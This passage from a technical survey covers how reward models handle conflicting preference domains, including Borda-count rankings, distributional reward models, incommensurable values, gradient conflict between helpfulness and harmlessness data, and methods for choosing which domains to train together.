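Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. It could be the annotator's identity, the instructions the annotator followed, or the value domain a pair came from. When there are only two responses, as in the 70–30 example, the model gives the majority's choice the higher score, but with three or more it may not.

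They proved that a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on such data ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting score named after an 18th-century French mathematician. The Borda count of response *a* is its average chance of winning a comparison:

BC(a) = average over all responses b of p(a, b)

Here p(a, b) is the share of labels that favour *a* over *b*. At the minimum of the loss, the average win rate that the scores imply for each response equals its average win rate in the labels. Since a higher score always implies a higher average win rate, the scores rank the responses in the same order as the Borda counts. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give each response any score.

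An example from their appendix, recast here with ten annotators, shows how the result can differ from both the majority and the average. The first three rows give each response's value to each annotator.

| Annotators | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Three | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| One | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average value | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Comparisons won | 60% | 65% | 25% |

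A has the highest average value, and six of the ten annotators prefer it to B. But nine of the ten prefer B to C, which lifts B's overall win rate above A's, so the reward model ranks B first. Fitting Bradley-Terry scores to these labels gives about 1.17 for B, 1.03 for A and 0 for C. These scores imply that 46% of annotators prefer A to B, but 60% actually do. If the rows were three domains supplying 60%, 30% and 10% of the labels, the reward model would rank B above A, even though the largest domain prefers A.

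Whether A or B wins also depends on C. Without C, A would win. Adding near copies of C would strengthen B's lead, because B beats C more often than A does. Halpern and colleagues point out in their survey that language models tend to produce many slightly different versions of the same answer. A reward model's preference between two responses can therefore depend on how often a third answer appeared in the data.

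The survey also notes that Borda count favours widely acceptable responses over ones that people either love or hate. That can produce sensible compromises or bland answers, but it does not reliably find the most valuable compromise. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) constructs a case in which the strategy with the highest total value loses because it is never the best for any single query. The paper traces this to rankings, which do not record how much better one option is than another.

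More labels of the same kind cannot supply the missing information. Suppose two domains provide half the labels each, and response A is worth 0 in both. If B is worth 3 in one domain and −1 in the other, its average is 1 and it should win. If B is worth 1 and −3, its average is −1 and it should lose. The labels split evenly in both cases, so no algorithm that sees only these labels can tell the two cases apart. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for different types of user, and finds that ranking responses by average reward requires information about the annotators.

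This is less of a problem for joint training than it sounds, because developers usually know which dataset each pair came from. They usually discard that information when they pool the data, but they could keep it, for instance by stating the criterion in the prompt.

Hidden context also does limited damage when the domains mostly agree. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) applies the Borda result to pairs that are consistent across contexts. If every domain prefers *a* to *b*, *a* wins at least as many comparisons against every other response as *b* does, so it still ranks above *b*. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that if hidden context acts like the same kind of random noise for every response, the model's ranking matches the ranking by average value.

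### A distribution instead of a single score

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose is distributional preference learning, in which the reward model outputs a range of possible scores for each response. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation *s*. Its loss for a pair in which annotators preferred *a* to *b* is:

L = −log Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the expression inside the logarithm is the probability that a score drawn for *a* exceeds one drawn for *b*. The other version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. A response rated high for helpfulness and low for harmlessness should get a wide distribution in both versions, however much data the model has.

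A developer can then rank responses by a low quantile of the distribution instead of its mean. Suppose a harmful answer has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, while a refusal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful answer ranks higher by mean, but the refusal ranks higher by the more cautious 1% quantile, which is about −0.2 for the refusal and −1.5 for the harmful answer.

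Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this by training 7-billion-parameter reward models on the helpful-harmless data. Because the models could identify the domain from the original prompts, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the pairs by the opposite standard. They then tested the models on 187 jailbreak prompts, each with one safe and one harmful response, and on ordinary helpfulness pairs.

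| Training data and scoring | Preferred the harmful response | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, mean and variance, 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both, ten-value distribution, 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The single-score unified model was worse than the helpfulness specialist on helpfulness and worse than the harmlessness specialist on jailbreaks. It trained for one pass and the specialists for two, which kept the number of training steps similar but may account for some of the difference. More importantly, the relabelling deliberately hid the domain, so the experiment is good evidence that negative transfer occurs when the domain can't be identified, but only weak evidence that Anthropic's original data causes it.

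The distributions reflected the hidden context. In the mean-and-variance version, the input explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone, but only 53% for the combined data. The protection against jailbreaks came entirely from the cautious ranking. Without it, the distributional models preferred the harmful response in 30.5% and 32.1% of cases, more often than the ordinary unified model. With cautious ranking, the mean-and-variance version improved on the ordinary model by only nine of the 187 prompts, which could be chance, and the ten-value version improved by 22.

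Ranking by the 1% quantile makes a low rating under any one standard almost enough to reject a response. This is sensible for jailbreaks, but it would also penalise a frank medical answer that helpfulness annotators valued and harmlessness annotators disliked. Choosing a quantile therefore involves deciding which values take priority.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) later showed that doubling every mean and every standard deviation of these distributions leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged, as does adding a constant to every mean. Both changes preserve the order of the quantiles, so the cautious ranking still works. However, comparisons alone do not determine the size of a standard deviation, so it is hard to say how contested a response is.

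Fang and colleagues solve this with two extra labels per response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. The probabilities of exceeding each threshold are enough to calculate the mean and standard deviation. In their experiments, the labels came from another reward model or a language-model judge, so they can reflect how that model resolves conflicts between values.

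*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) instead represents disagreement with several reward models, trained so that their weighted votes match the proportions of annotators who prefer each response. In the 70–30 example, models with 70% of the total weight would score A higher, and the rest would score B higher. The method needs no record of who gave which label, but it cannot recover the groups behind the disagreement. If annotators split evenly on two prompts, the proportions do not show whether the same people agreed with each other both times.

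Keeping annotators' identities in the data allows more precise methods. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes one that trains a few scoring heads on a shared model and gives each annotator a small set of weights for combining them, so fitting a new annotator takes only a few comparisons. However, a policy in training still needs one number for each response, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that pluralistic methods change whose preferences are counted without settling how to combine them.

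### Values without an exchange rate

Combining helpfulness and harmlessness into one number requires an exchange rate between them, and some philosophers argue that for certain choices no rate is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. The standard example, from Joseph Raz, is a choice between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but if they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and it does not seem to be.

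No scalar reward model can reproduce this pattern. Given any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, and if they are equal, any increase in one makes it larger. Kangyu Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that the problem would remain even if all the experts agreed, because they could be certain both about which values matter and that no precise set of weights is the right one. *The Specification Trap* (2025), drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, likewise argues that value conflicts in general have no correct weighting that better data could reveal.

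The way developers collect preferences hides such cases. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that annotators generally have to pick a response and cannot answer that the two are incomparable. An even split in the labels may therefore mean that everyone was indifferent, that two groups disagreed, or that individual annotators found no basis for choosing. Wang doubts that adding an "incommensurable" button would help much, because most people would struggle to tell incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty.

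According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, some philosophers reject this argument and hold that such options do have a definite ranking that we cannot discover. Others, including John Broome, attribute the difficulty to vagueness in words like "better". Even if Raz is right, incommensurability holds between particular options, and two values can be hard to trade off in one case and easy in another. Almost anyone can prefer a refusal to a good bank-robbery plan without knowing exactly how much weight each value deserves. The objection applies mainly to closer cases, such as how much detail to give an adult who asks about the risks of a dangerous sport.

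A deployed system must still respond in those cases, even if only by refusing or asking a question, and the reward model has to score that response. Wang accepts that handing every hard choice back to a person would defeat the purpose of some systems, such as self-driving cars. Choosing without an exchange rate can also arguably be rational. On a view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates with the economist Amartya Sen, a choice is justified if no available option is better. Either of two incommensurable responses would then be acceptable, so a reward model would not be wrong to favor one.

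This reply justifies the individual choice better than it justifies the score, because policy training can turn a small, arbitrary preference into a response the model gives almost every time. If training penalises drift from the original model by λ·KL, the theoretically optimal policy multiplies the original odds between two responses by e^(gap/λ), where the gap is the difference between their scores. If λ is 0.1 and the gap is 0.2, the odds of the favoured response rise by a factor of 7.4. A model that originally gave both responses equally often would then give the favoured one 88% of the time.

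Wang suggests using several reward models with slightly different weights and treating a choice as settled only when they all agree. Suppose response A scores 8 for helpfulness and 4 for harmlessness, while B scores 5 and 7. With equal weights both average 6, so raising A's helpfulness to 8.5 makes it the winner. If two models instead give helpfulness weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the first prefers B and the second prefers A, both before and after the improvement. The small improvement therefore doesn't settle the choice, as in Raz's careers example. Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) had earlier explored similar alternatives to a single objective, including preferences that leave some options unranked.

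Wang presented the proposal as a concept and did not test it. It would cost more than a single model, and someone would have to choose the range of acceptable weights and decide what the system does when the models disagree. The system could show the user both answers, ask for more context or follow a published default.

Incommensurable pairs also complicate the measurement of negative transfer. On such a pair, the helpfulness specialist and the harmlessness specialist can each match their own labels perfectly while preferring opposite responses. A unified model with one score then has to do worse than one of them on that pair, however well it learned.

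## Gradient conflict in a shared reward model

Joint training can harm a domain even when a single score could fit every label, because training may not find that score. Each domain's data push the shared parameters in a different direction, and researchers measure the difference using gradients. The gradient of a loss gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training moves the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction. In joint training, each domain has its own loss and gradient, but each step updates the parameters for all domains at once.

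### The effect of a joint step on one domain

Suppose *n* domains have losses L₁ to Lₙ and gradients g₁ to gₙ, and a team weights them equally. A step of size η changes the parameters by −(η/n)(g₁ + … + gₙ). For a small step, the change in a loss is roughly the inner product of its gradient with the change in the parameters. (An inner product multiplies matching entries and adds the results.) For domain *i* this gives:

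change in Lᵢ ≈ −(η/n) · (‖gᵢ‖² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ gᵢ·gⱼ)

The first term in the brackets is the squared length of the domain's own gradient, and it always lowers the loss. Each of the other terms lowers the loss further if its inner product is positive and raises it if negative. A negative inner product is called a gradient conflict, and it means that a small step on one domain alone would raise the other's loss. The joint step may still lower both losses, because each domain's own term can outweigh the negative inner product.

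Suppose a model has two parameters and is trained on two domains whose gradients are (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8). Both gradients have length 1, and their inner product is −0.6, so they conflict. Their average is (0.2, 0.4), which has an inner product of 0.2 with each gradient, so a small joint step lowers both losses. But the conflict slows training. At the same learning rate, a step on the first domain alone would lower its loss about five times as much.

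Tripling the length of the second gradient, from (−0.6, 0.8) to (−1.8, 2.4), leaves its cosine with the first gradient, (1, 0), at −0.6, but the average of the two becomes (−0.4, 1.2). The inner product of this average with the first gradient is −0.4, so a small step against the average raises the first loss while the second falls quickly. With a cosine of −0.6 and equal weights, the loss with the shorter gradient rises once the other gradient is more than 1.67 times as long. Many papers report only the cosine, but without the lengths, readers can't tell whether a joint step does harm.

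The domains' shares of the data matter in the same way. About 27% of Anthropic's data is harmlessness data. If a team pools all the data and both gradients have the same length, the harmlessness loss rises when the cosine between them is below −0.27/0.73, or about −0.37, while the helpfulness loss does not rise at any cosine. If the team sampled both domains equally, neither loss could rise.

### The Bradley-Terry gradient

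For a reward model, the gradient has a particular form. If Δ is the score gap, the Bradley-Terry loss −log σ(Δ) has a derivative of −(1 − σ(Δ)) with respect to Δ. By the chain rule:

∇L = −(1 − σ(Δ)) · ∇Δ

Zeng and colleagues use the same expression. ∇Δ is the direction in parameter space that widens the gap fastest, and 1 − σ(Δ) sets how strongly the pair pushes in that direction. For a pair *a* from one domain and a pair *b* from another, the inner product of the gradients is:

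∇Lₐ·∇L_b = (1 − σ(Δₐ)) · (1 − σ(Δ_b)) · (∇Δₐ·∇Δ_b)

The first two factors multiply to 0.25 when both gaps are 0, and to 0.0022, about 110 times less, when both gaps are 3. Two pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore add almost nothing to the conflict, even if their directions are completely opposed.

Most of the conflict comes from pairs that the model scores almost equally or ranks incorrectly. Suppose a domain has 90 pairs with a reward gap of 3 and 10 pairs with a gap of −3. The 10 incorrectly ranked pairs contribute about 69% of the total gradient weight. If annotators mislabelled those pairs, much of the measured conflict with another domain comes from label noise. This is plausible in the helpful-harmless data, where Anthropic's researchers often disagreed with the crowdworkers.

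Gradient conflict can also persist throughout training without doing lasting harm. The earlier score for compliance and refusal is an example. It has one feature, *c*, for complying and another, *ch*, for complying with a harmful request, and only the weights on these two features are trainable. For a harmless request, the preferred response complies, and its features minus those of the rejected response are (1, 0). For a harmful request, the preferred response refuses, and the difference is (−1, −1). These differences are the directions ∇Δ for the two pairs. Their inner product is −1 and their cosine is −0.71, and neither changes during training.

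Yet the weights (1, −2) rank both pairs correctly, and ordinary training on the summed losses finds weights like these. If both weights start at 0, the first step widens the reward gap on the harmful request and leaves the gap on the harmless one unchanged. The harmful pair's gradient then shrinks, the harmless pair begins to improve, and both losses eventually approach zero. The conflict only slows training slightly here, although a cosine of −0.71 would alarm most people who monitor joint training.

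### Steps that lower both losses

Several methods change the joint step so that no domain gets worse. The best known is the projection that Yu and colleagues proposed in 2020 in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*. Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, build on its rule. If two gradients have a negative inner product, the method removes from each the part that points against the other:

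g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) · g₂

The same formula with the labels swapped gives g₂′. For the gradients (1, 0) and (−1.8, 2.4), the inner product is −1.8. The first becomes (1, 0) + 0.2 · (−1.8, 2.4) = (0.64, 0.48), and the second becomes (−1.8, 2.4) + 1.8 · (1, 0) = (0, 2.4). Their average is (0.32, 1.44), and a small enough descent step using this average lowers both losses. With two domains, this always works unless the gradients are exactly opposite. With three or more, removing one conflict can create another.

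Min-norm weighting instead averages the gradients using nonnegative weights that sum to 1, chosen to make the average as short as possible. Here the first gradient gets 79% of the weight. Unless one domain gets all the weight, the resulting step lowers both losses at the same rate.

A third method, conflict-averse gradient descent, starts from the average gradient and searches within a set distance of it for the step that most helps the worst-off domain. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method to language models. The table compares the three methods on the second pair of gradients, with the third method's search distance set to half the length of the average gradient.

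| Method | Step direction | First loss falls by | Second loss falls by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | (−0.40, 1.20) | −0.40 (it rises) | 3.60 |
| Projection, averaged | (0.32, 1.44) | 0.32 | 2.88 |
| Min-norm weights | (0.42, 0.49) | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Conflict-averse | (0.23, 1.20) | 0.23 | 2.46 |
| Fixed weights of 0.75 and 0.25 | (0.30, 0.60) | 0.30 | 0.90 |

None of these methods can resolve a true label conflict, because the two domains' gradients on the pair are exactly opposite at every score gap. Projection removes both gradients, and min-norm weighting finds weights that cancel them. If a dataset contained only such pairs, these methods would leave the score gap at its initial value. Summing the losses would at least move the gap to 0.85, which matches a 70–30 split in the labels.

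Points like these are Pareto critical, which means that no small step lowers every loss. Chen and colleagues warn that min-norm weighting may stop at an arbitrary Pareto critical point that doesn't reflect the trade-off the user asked for. The balance between helpfulness and harmlessness can then depend on the model's random starting point.

### MORE, an early test on reward models

In December 2023, Zeng and colleagues applied min-norm weighting to reward models in a method they called MORE. They drew about 40,000 training pairs from each of their five preference datasets, repeating pairs from the smaller ones to keep the mixture balanced. Each training step had four parts:

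1. Draw 16 pairs from each dataset, for a batch of 80.
2. Compute the gradient of each dataset's loss, but only for the parameters of the scalar head.
3. Find the five min-norm weights for these gradients.
4. Update the whole model on the losses weighted in this way.

Restricting step 2 to the scalar head reduces the compute the method needs, because the head has only a few thousand parameters and the rest of the model has billions. But the resulting weights do not account for any conflict in the rest of the model.

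The reasoning behind MORE is weaker than the procedure. Zeng and colleagues treat each score as the sum of a shared reward, which reflects preferences common to all the datasets, and a "reward drift" specific to one of them. They say the weights reduce the drift. But each gradient in step 2 contains both parts, so shortening the combined gradient can also cancel some of the shared part.

They compared MORE with specialists and with plain mixing, which trains on the pooled data without adjusting the weights. Accuracy in the table is the average of their results on the five datasets.

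| Model | Specialists' accuracy | Plain mixing | MORE | Specialists' calibration error | Plain mixing | MORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 65.5% | 62.6% | 63.3% | 0.036 | 0.054 | 0.036 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 65.4% | 64.0% | 64.0% | 0.034 | 0.046 | 0.037 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 69.4% | 70.1% | 70.3% | 0.033 | 0.057 | 0.046 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 70.9% | 70.9% | 70.3% | 0.028 | 0.056 | 0.050 |

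MORE barely changed accuracy, which rose 0.7 points on the smallest model and fell 0.6 on the largest. The 7-billion-parameter model's calibration error fell from 0.028 to 0.014, as mentioned earlier, but only on the helpfulness and harmlessness data. Across all five datasets, the error fell by a fifth but stayed well above the specialists' error.

At 13 billion parameters, the model trained with plain mixing was as accurate as the specialists, but its calibration error was twice as large. Mixing worsened calibration at every size, so these models show negative transfer that, at the larger sizes, can't be detected from accuracy alone.

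Zeng and colleagues also used the reward models to train a policy, the 7-billion-parameter chat model Alpaca. For each prompt, Alpaca wrote four answers, and they fine-tuned it on the one with the highest score. When the reward models had 7 billion parameters, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained with MORE in 45% of comparisons and the policy trained with plain mixing in 32%. The rest were ties.

It is unclear whether MORE worked by resolving conflict. Min-norm weights favour datasets with small gradients, which tend to be those the model already ranks well. Hard pairs therefore get less influence, and extreme scores become rarer. On helpfulness test pairs, the unusually large positive gaps shrank from an average of 1.05 to 0.81. Rescaling the scores can also reduce calibration error, so a fair test would compare MORE with a plainly mixed model after rescaling. Zeng and colleagues compared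 it only with plain mixing, the specialists and an average of the specialists' scores.

### Whether plain summing does as well

Two papers had challenged the special optimizers before MORE appeared. Kurin and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, argued that adding the losses works as well as these optimizers when training includes the usual regularization to limit overfitting. They suggested that many special optimizers act as regularizers. Xin and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, found no gain over a weighted sum of losses with well-chosen weights. Neither paper studied reward models, but both arguments apply to any network with shared parameters.

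The last row of the table of methods shows why the critics may be right. Fixed weights of 0.75 and 0.25 lower both losses in the example without any projection. For any two gradients that are not exactly opposite, some set of weights will do this, because min-norm weighting is itself a weighted sum.

Joint training also tends to reverse damage from earlier steps, because a preference pair's gradient grows as its score gap shrinks. A step that raises one domain's loss may therefore do no harm by the end of training.

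Chen and colleagues defend the special optimizers, arguing that a fixed weighted sum can miss steps that would improve every objective. They also argue that weights should express what the user wants instead of compensating for gradient lengths. Their experiments use direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Its loss has the Bradley-Terry form, so their results are closer to reward modelling than most work on policies. In their version of conflict-averse descent, a domain's influence on the correction cannot exceed the weight the user gave that domain. They report better trade-offs on summarization and safety than earlier methods of this kind.

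However, their own convergence theorem narrows the disagreement by showing that any point their method converges to is also a stationary point of the plain weighted loss, where that loss has zero gradient. Plain training with the same weights could in principle stop there too. The two methods may still end at different points, since a large network has many stationary points, but the case for the special optimizer then depends on experiments.

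The largest recent experiments train policies by reinforcement learning, so they are only indirect evidence about reward models. Lu and Jiang compared nine weighting methods. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, min-norm weighting did much worse than a plain weighted sum, with mathematics accuracy falling 0.42 from its peak, compared with 0.14 for the sum. On Qwen3-1.7B, only the plain sum showed interference, with a fall of 0.20. The plain sum's relative performance depended on the starting model, which is a good reason to distrust any ranking of optimizers based on one model.

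Cai and colleagues found clearer gains from projection. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on equal amounts of mathematics and chat data. They applied the projection separately within each module, such as an attention block, so that a conflict in one module would not alter the updates to the others.

| Training method | Llama, average score | Qwen, average score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mixing | 25.9 | 40.4 |
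| Projection on the whole gradient | 30.1 | 44.2 |
| Projection module by module | 30.2 | 44.9 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from projection itself, and splitting it by module added 0.1 and 0.7 points. The split mattered more when instruction-following was added as a third domain for Llama. Plain mixing then scored 27.3, ordinary projection 30.3 and the modular version 32.6.

*One Step, One Lead* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) then tested the modular method on four domains and two larger Qwen models. The method raised the average score from 0.430 to 0.456 on the 30-billion-parameter model but lowered it from 0.351 to 0.327 on the 8-billion-parameter model, mainly because the code score fell from 0.212 to 0.088.

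They also tried ordinary training with a small penalty for drifting from the original model. On the 8-billion-parameter model, this reached 0.370, better than the modular method and close to the 0.374 of their own more elaborate optimizer. On the 30-billion-parameter model, it had almost no effect. Kurin and colleagues would predict the 8-billion result but not the 30-billion one. For a reward model, it makes sense to tune the domain weights and the regularization first, and to credit a special optimizer only with any further improvement.

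### Conflict as a predictor of damage

If gradient conflict causes negative transfer, runs with more conflict should show more damage. Lin and colleagues tested this with a 4-billion-parameter policy that took one step on mathematics and then one on chat in each run. They compared the two domains' gradients at the starting point and measured how much the chat step reduced the probability of the policy's earlier answers to other mathematics problems. The gradients were aligned in 9 of 16 runs, yet some of those runs still showed substantial damage. Across 32 runs, the rank correlation between conflict and damage was −0.19, too close to zero to be useful. Scoring conflict separately for different types of module gave a correlation of −0.22.

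These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Each step used only two prompts per domain, so the gradients were noisy. The conflict score counted every aligned run as zero, so many runs tied. A lower probability for old answers doesn't necessarily mean more wrong answers. The chat step came after the mathematics step, so the design is closer to a test of forgetting than to joint training.

Still, aligned gradients are not a guarantee, partly because of the optimizer. Zeng and colleagues, like most people who train language models, used a version of Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. Adam's first step moves every parameter by about the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient.

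Suppose the mathematics gradient is (1, −2) and the chat gradient is (3, 1). Their inner product is 1, so a small, ordinary gradient descent step on chat would lower the mathematics loss. Adam's first step on chat uses roughly the direction (1, 1), whose inner product with the mathematics gradient is −1, so the mathematics loss rises. Predictions of a step's effect should therefore be based on the step the optimizer takes.

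Curvature is another reason. Inner products describe a loss well only over short distances. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* gives an exact formula for the change in a domain's loss when the parameters move by δ:

change in L = g·δ + ½ δᵀH̄δ

Here H̄ is the loss's curvature, averaged along the path with more weight near the start. If a model has already learned mathematics well, *g* is close to zero, and so is its inner product with any other gradient, but the second term can still be large. For example, if the loss is 50x² and the model is at the minimum, x = 0, moving x by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5, even though the gradient at the minimum is zero.

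The paper's experiments fit this account. The cosine between the mathematics and question-answering gradients stayed near zero throughout joint training on four domains. But when a policy trained on mathematics was then trained on question answering, its mathematics score fell from 66.5 to 59.9. Joint training lowered the mathematics score much less. The jointly trained policy scored 64.8 on mathematics, compared with 66.8 for a specialist, and 48.6 on code, compared with 52.7. It scored slightly higher than the specialist on creative writing. These are single runs, so the smaller gaps may be noise.

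A cosine near zero can also hide conflict in parts of the network. The inner product for a whole network is the sum of the inner products for its parts, so strong conflict in one attention block can cancel strong agreement in another. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* found both patterns between mathematics and question answering. Two unrelated directions in a space with billions of dimensions would also usually have a cosine near zero.

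Conflict is somewhat informative when researchers measure it locally and combine it with other criteria. In the same paper, the researchers undid 1.3% of the question-answering update, choosing neurons that were active in both domains and that the update had changed a lot. This recovered 9.6% of the lost mathematics accuracy. When they also required the two domains' updates to point in opposing directions, they recovered 20.4%. Undoing a random 1.3% recovered nothing.

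Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, found a stronger relationship in safety training, which is closer to the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. For each attention head, they multiplied a measure of gradient conflict by a measure of how much general ability, compared with safety, depended on that head. They then fine-tuned chat models on safety data, updating only a quarter of the heads at a time. For Qwen2.5-7B, whose average general score was 76.9 before training, the results were:

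| Heads updated | General score afterwards | Safety score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring quarter | 54.8 | 77.3 |
| Random quarter | 70.5 | 78.6 |
| Lowest-scoring quarter | 73.3 | 81.5 |

Across three models, the combined score correlated with the loss of general ability per unit of safety gained, with coefficients from 0.73 to 0.95. The second factor may explain much of this correlation, since changing heads that general ability depends on is risky whether or not the gradients conflict. According to the paper, gradient conflict alone is not enough to identify risky heads.

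Other joint training shows little damage. *To Mix or To Merge* trained one policy on mathematics, code, science, instruction-following and tool use together. With similar compute, the policy scored an average of 4.15 points higher than five specialists across nine benchmarks. The paper infers from these scores that gradient interference was small, but it did not measure the gradients. Gradients can conflict strongly even when final scores are good, as the compliance example shows.

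All of this evidence on damage comes from policies, and reward models may be easier to predict. A policy generates its own training examples, so its gradients change as its answers do. Lu and Jiang found interference even where the objectives' gradients did not strongly conflict, and accuracy in such runs can fall because the policy's outputs drift. A reward model's training pairs stay fixed. A team could take one joint training step, measure each domain's validation loss before and after, and compare the change with the one predicted from the gradients' inner products. Affinity scores are based on this kind of measurement and are used to choose which domains to train together.

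## Task affinity and shared structure between preference domains

Task affinity measures how much training on one domain helps or harms another. With a reliable measure, a team could decide before a full training run which preference domains to train together. The simplest measure is the inner product of two domains' gradients, but it covers only a single point in training and predicts harm poorly on its own. Researchers have also estimated affinity by training a model on every combination of tasks, by tracking how a step on one task changes the loss on another, and by comparing the tasks' data and solutions. They developed these methods for image and standard language tasks, which don't require weighing one value against another.

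### Training every combination

The most direct way to find out whether two tasks help each other is to train a network on both. Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019), in *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, did this for five computer vision tasks, using about 4 million images of building interiors. The tasks were labelling objects, estimating depth, estimating which way each surface faces, finding keypoints and finding edges. The researchers trained a network on each of the 2⁵ − 1 = 31 possible groups of tasks. They compared each two-task network with two single-task networks that each needed half as much compute to run, so the total compute was the same.

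Training two tasks together often affected them unequally. In a small network with 4 million parameters, edge detection was 34.6% worse when trained alongside object labelling, while object labelling was 3.1% better. Learning to predict which way surfaces face helped the other task in 15 of 16 networks, but the surface predictions themselves usually got worse.

The affinities also depended on the network and the data. Training with object labelling made edge detection 34.6% worse in the smaller network but 27.8% better in a larger one with 16.5 million parameters. Across all the pairs, the correlation between the two networks' results was only 0.08. When Standley and colleagues trained the larger network on 5% of the images, edge detection again got worse, by 21.9%. A matrix of affinities measured on a reward model with 1 billion parameters may therefore be a poor guide to the affinities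 in one with 8 billion.

This invented example shows how a team could use such results for preferences. Each entry is the change in accuracy, in points, on the column's domain when a reward model also trains on the row's domain, compared with a specialist trained only on the column's domain.

| Also trained on | Code | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | – | +3 | +1 |
| Helpfulness | +2 | – | −4 |
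| Harmlessness | −1 | +2 | – |

Helpfulness data harm harmlessness judgments here, but harmlessness data improve helpfulness judgments. Averaging the two effects gives −1, which hides the benefit to helpfulness. The team can predict the result of training on all three domains by averaging the effects of the other two domains on each one, an approximation that worked well for the vision tasks. Code would gain 0.5 points and helpfulness 2.5, while harmlessness would lose 1.5.

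If the team can train two reward models, it can do better. A model trained on code and helpfulness gains 2 points on code and 3 on helpfulness. A model trained on harmlessness and code gains 1 point on harmlessness. The second model is slightly worse than a specialist at judging code, but the team can use the first model for that.

Training a model on every group of domains soon becomes impractical as the number of domains grows. Ten domains form 1,023 groups, although only 55 contain one or two domains. Stopping training early takes less compute but is less accurate. In the small vision network, the correlation between losses after a fifth of the data and final losses was 0.49.

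Standley and colleagues also compared their results with published scores for transfer learning, in which a network trained on one task adapts to another. They found no correlation between the two in any of their settings. Good transfer from one preference dataset to another is therefore weak evidence that the two will train well together.

### The effect of one training step

Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, estimate every pairwise affinity in a single joint training run. At regular intervals, their method takes a trial step on task *i* alone, measures the loss on every other task using the same batch, and then restores the parameters. The affinity of *i* onto *j* is:

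Zᵢ→ⱼ = 1 − Lⱼ(after the step on i) / Lⱼ(before the step)

A positive value means that the step on *i* lowered the loss on *j*. The method averages these values over the whole run and chooses groups in which each task receives the highest average affinity from its partners.

For a small gradient descent step of size η, the loss on *j* changes by about −η gᵢ·gⱼ, which gives:

Zᵢ→ⱼ ≈ η · (gᵢ·gⱼ) / Lⱼ

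Affinity is asymmetric because the same inner product is divided by a different loss in each direction. Suppose a reward model has a loss of 0.2 on mathematics and 0.6 on chat, and a step on either domain raises the other's loss by 0.006. The affinity of chat onto mathematics is then −0.03, and the affinity of mathematics onto chat is −0.01.

Under this approximation, the two affinities between a pair of tasks have the same sign at any one small step, so the method can't detect cases where one task helps another but is harmed by it, as happened with object labelling and edge detection. Opposite signs can arise only from larger steps, where curvature matters, or from averaging over a run in which the inner product changes sign.

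On the five vision tasks, the method's groups still had a 10.0% lower test loss than a single network trained on all of them, and it found these groups 11.6 times faster than the method of averaging pairs. On nine facial attributes, it also beat grouping by the cosine similarity of gradients. Separating the attributes into groups worked better than training them all together with gradient projection, which suggests that choosing what to train together can matter more than adjusting the gradients.

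Choosing partners by affinity was less reliable when the differences between partners were small. For one of the nine attributes, this method gave the worst partner, because none had an especially high or low affinity. The best groups also changed with the training settings. When Fifty and colleagues took the best groups at twice the usual learning rate and used them at the usual rate, accuracy was 1.2% to 3.2% below that of the best groups for that rate. Measuring affinity only in the first quarter of training also gave worse groups, since almost all the tasks seemed to help each other at the very start.

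### Data, solutions and capacity in a linear model

Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, explain some of these effects with a model simple enough to solve. Its predictions for task *i* are:

predictions = Xᵢ · B · Aᵢ

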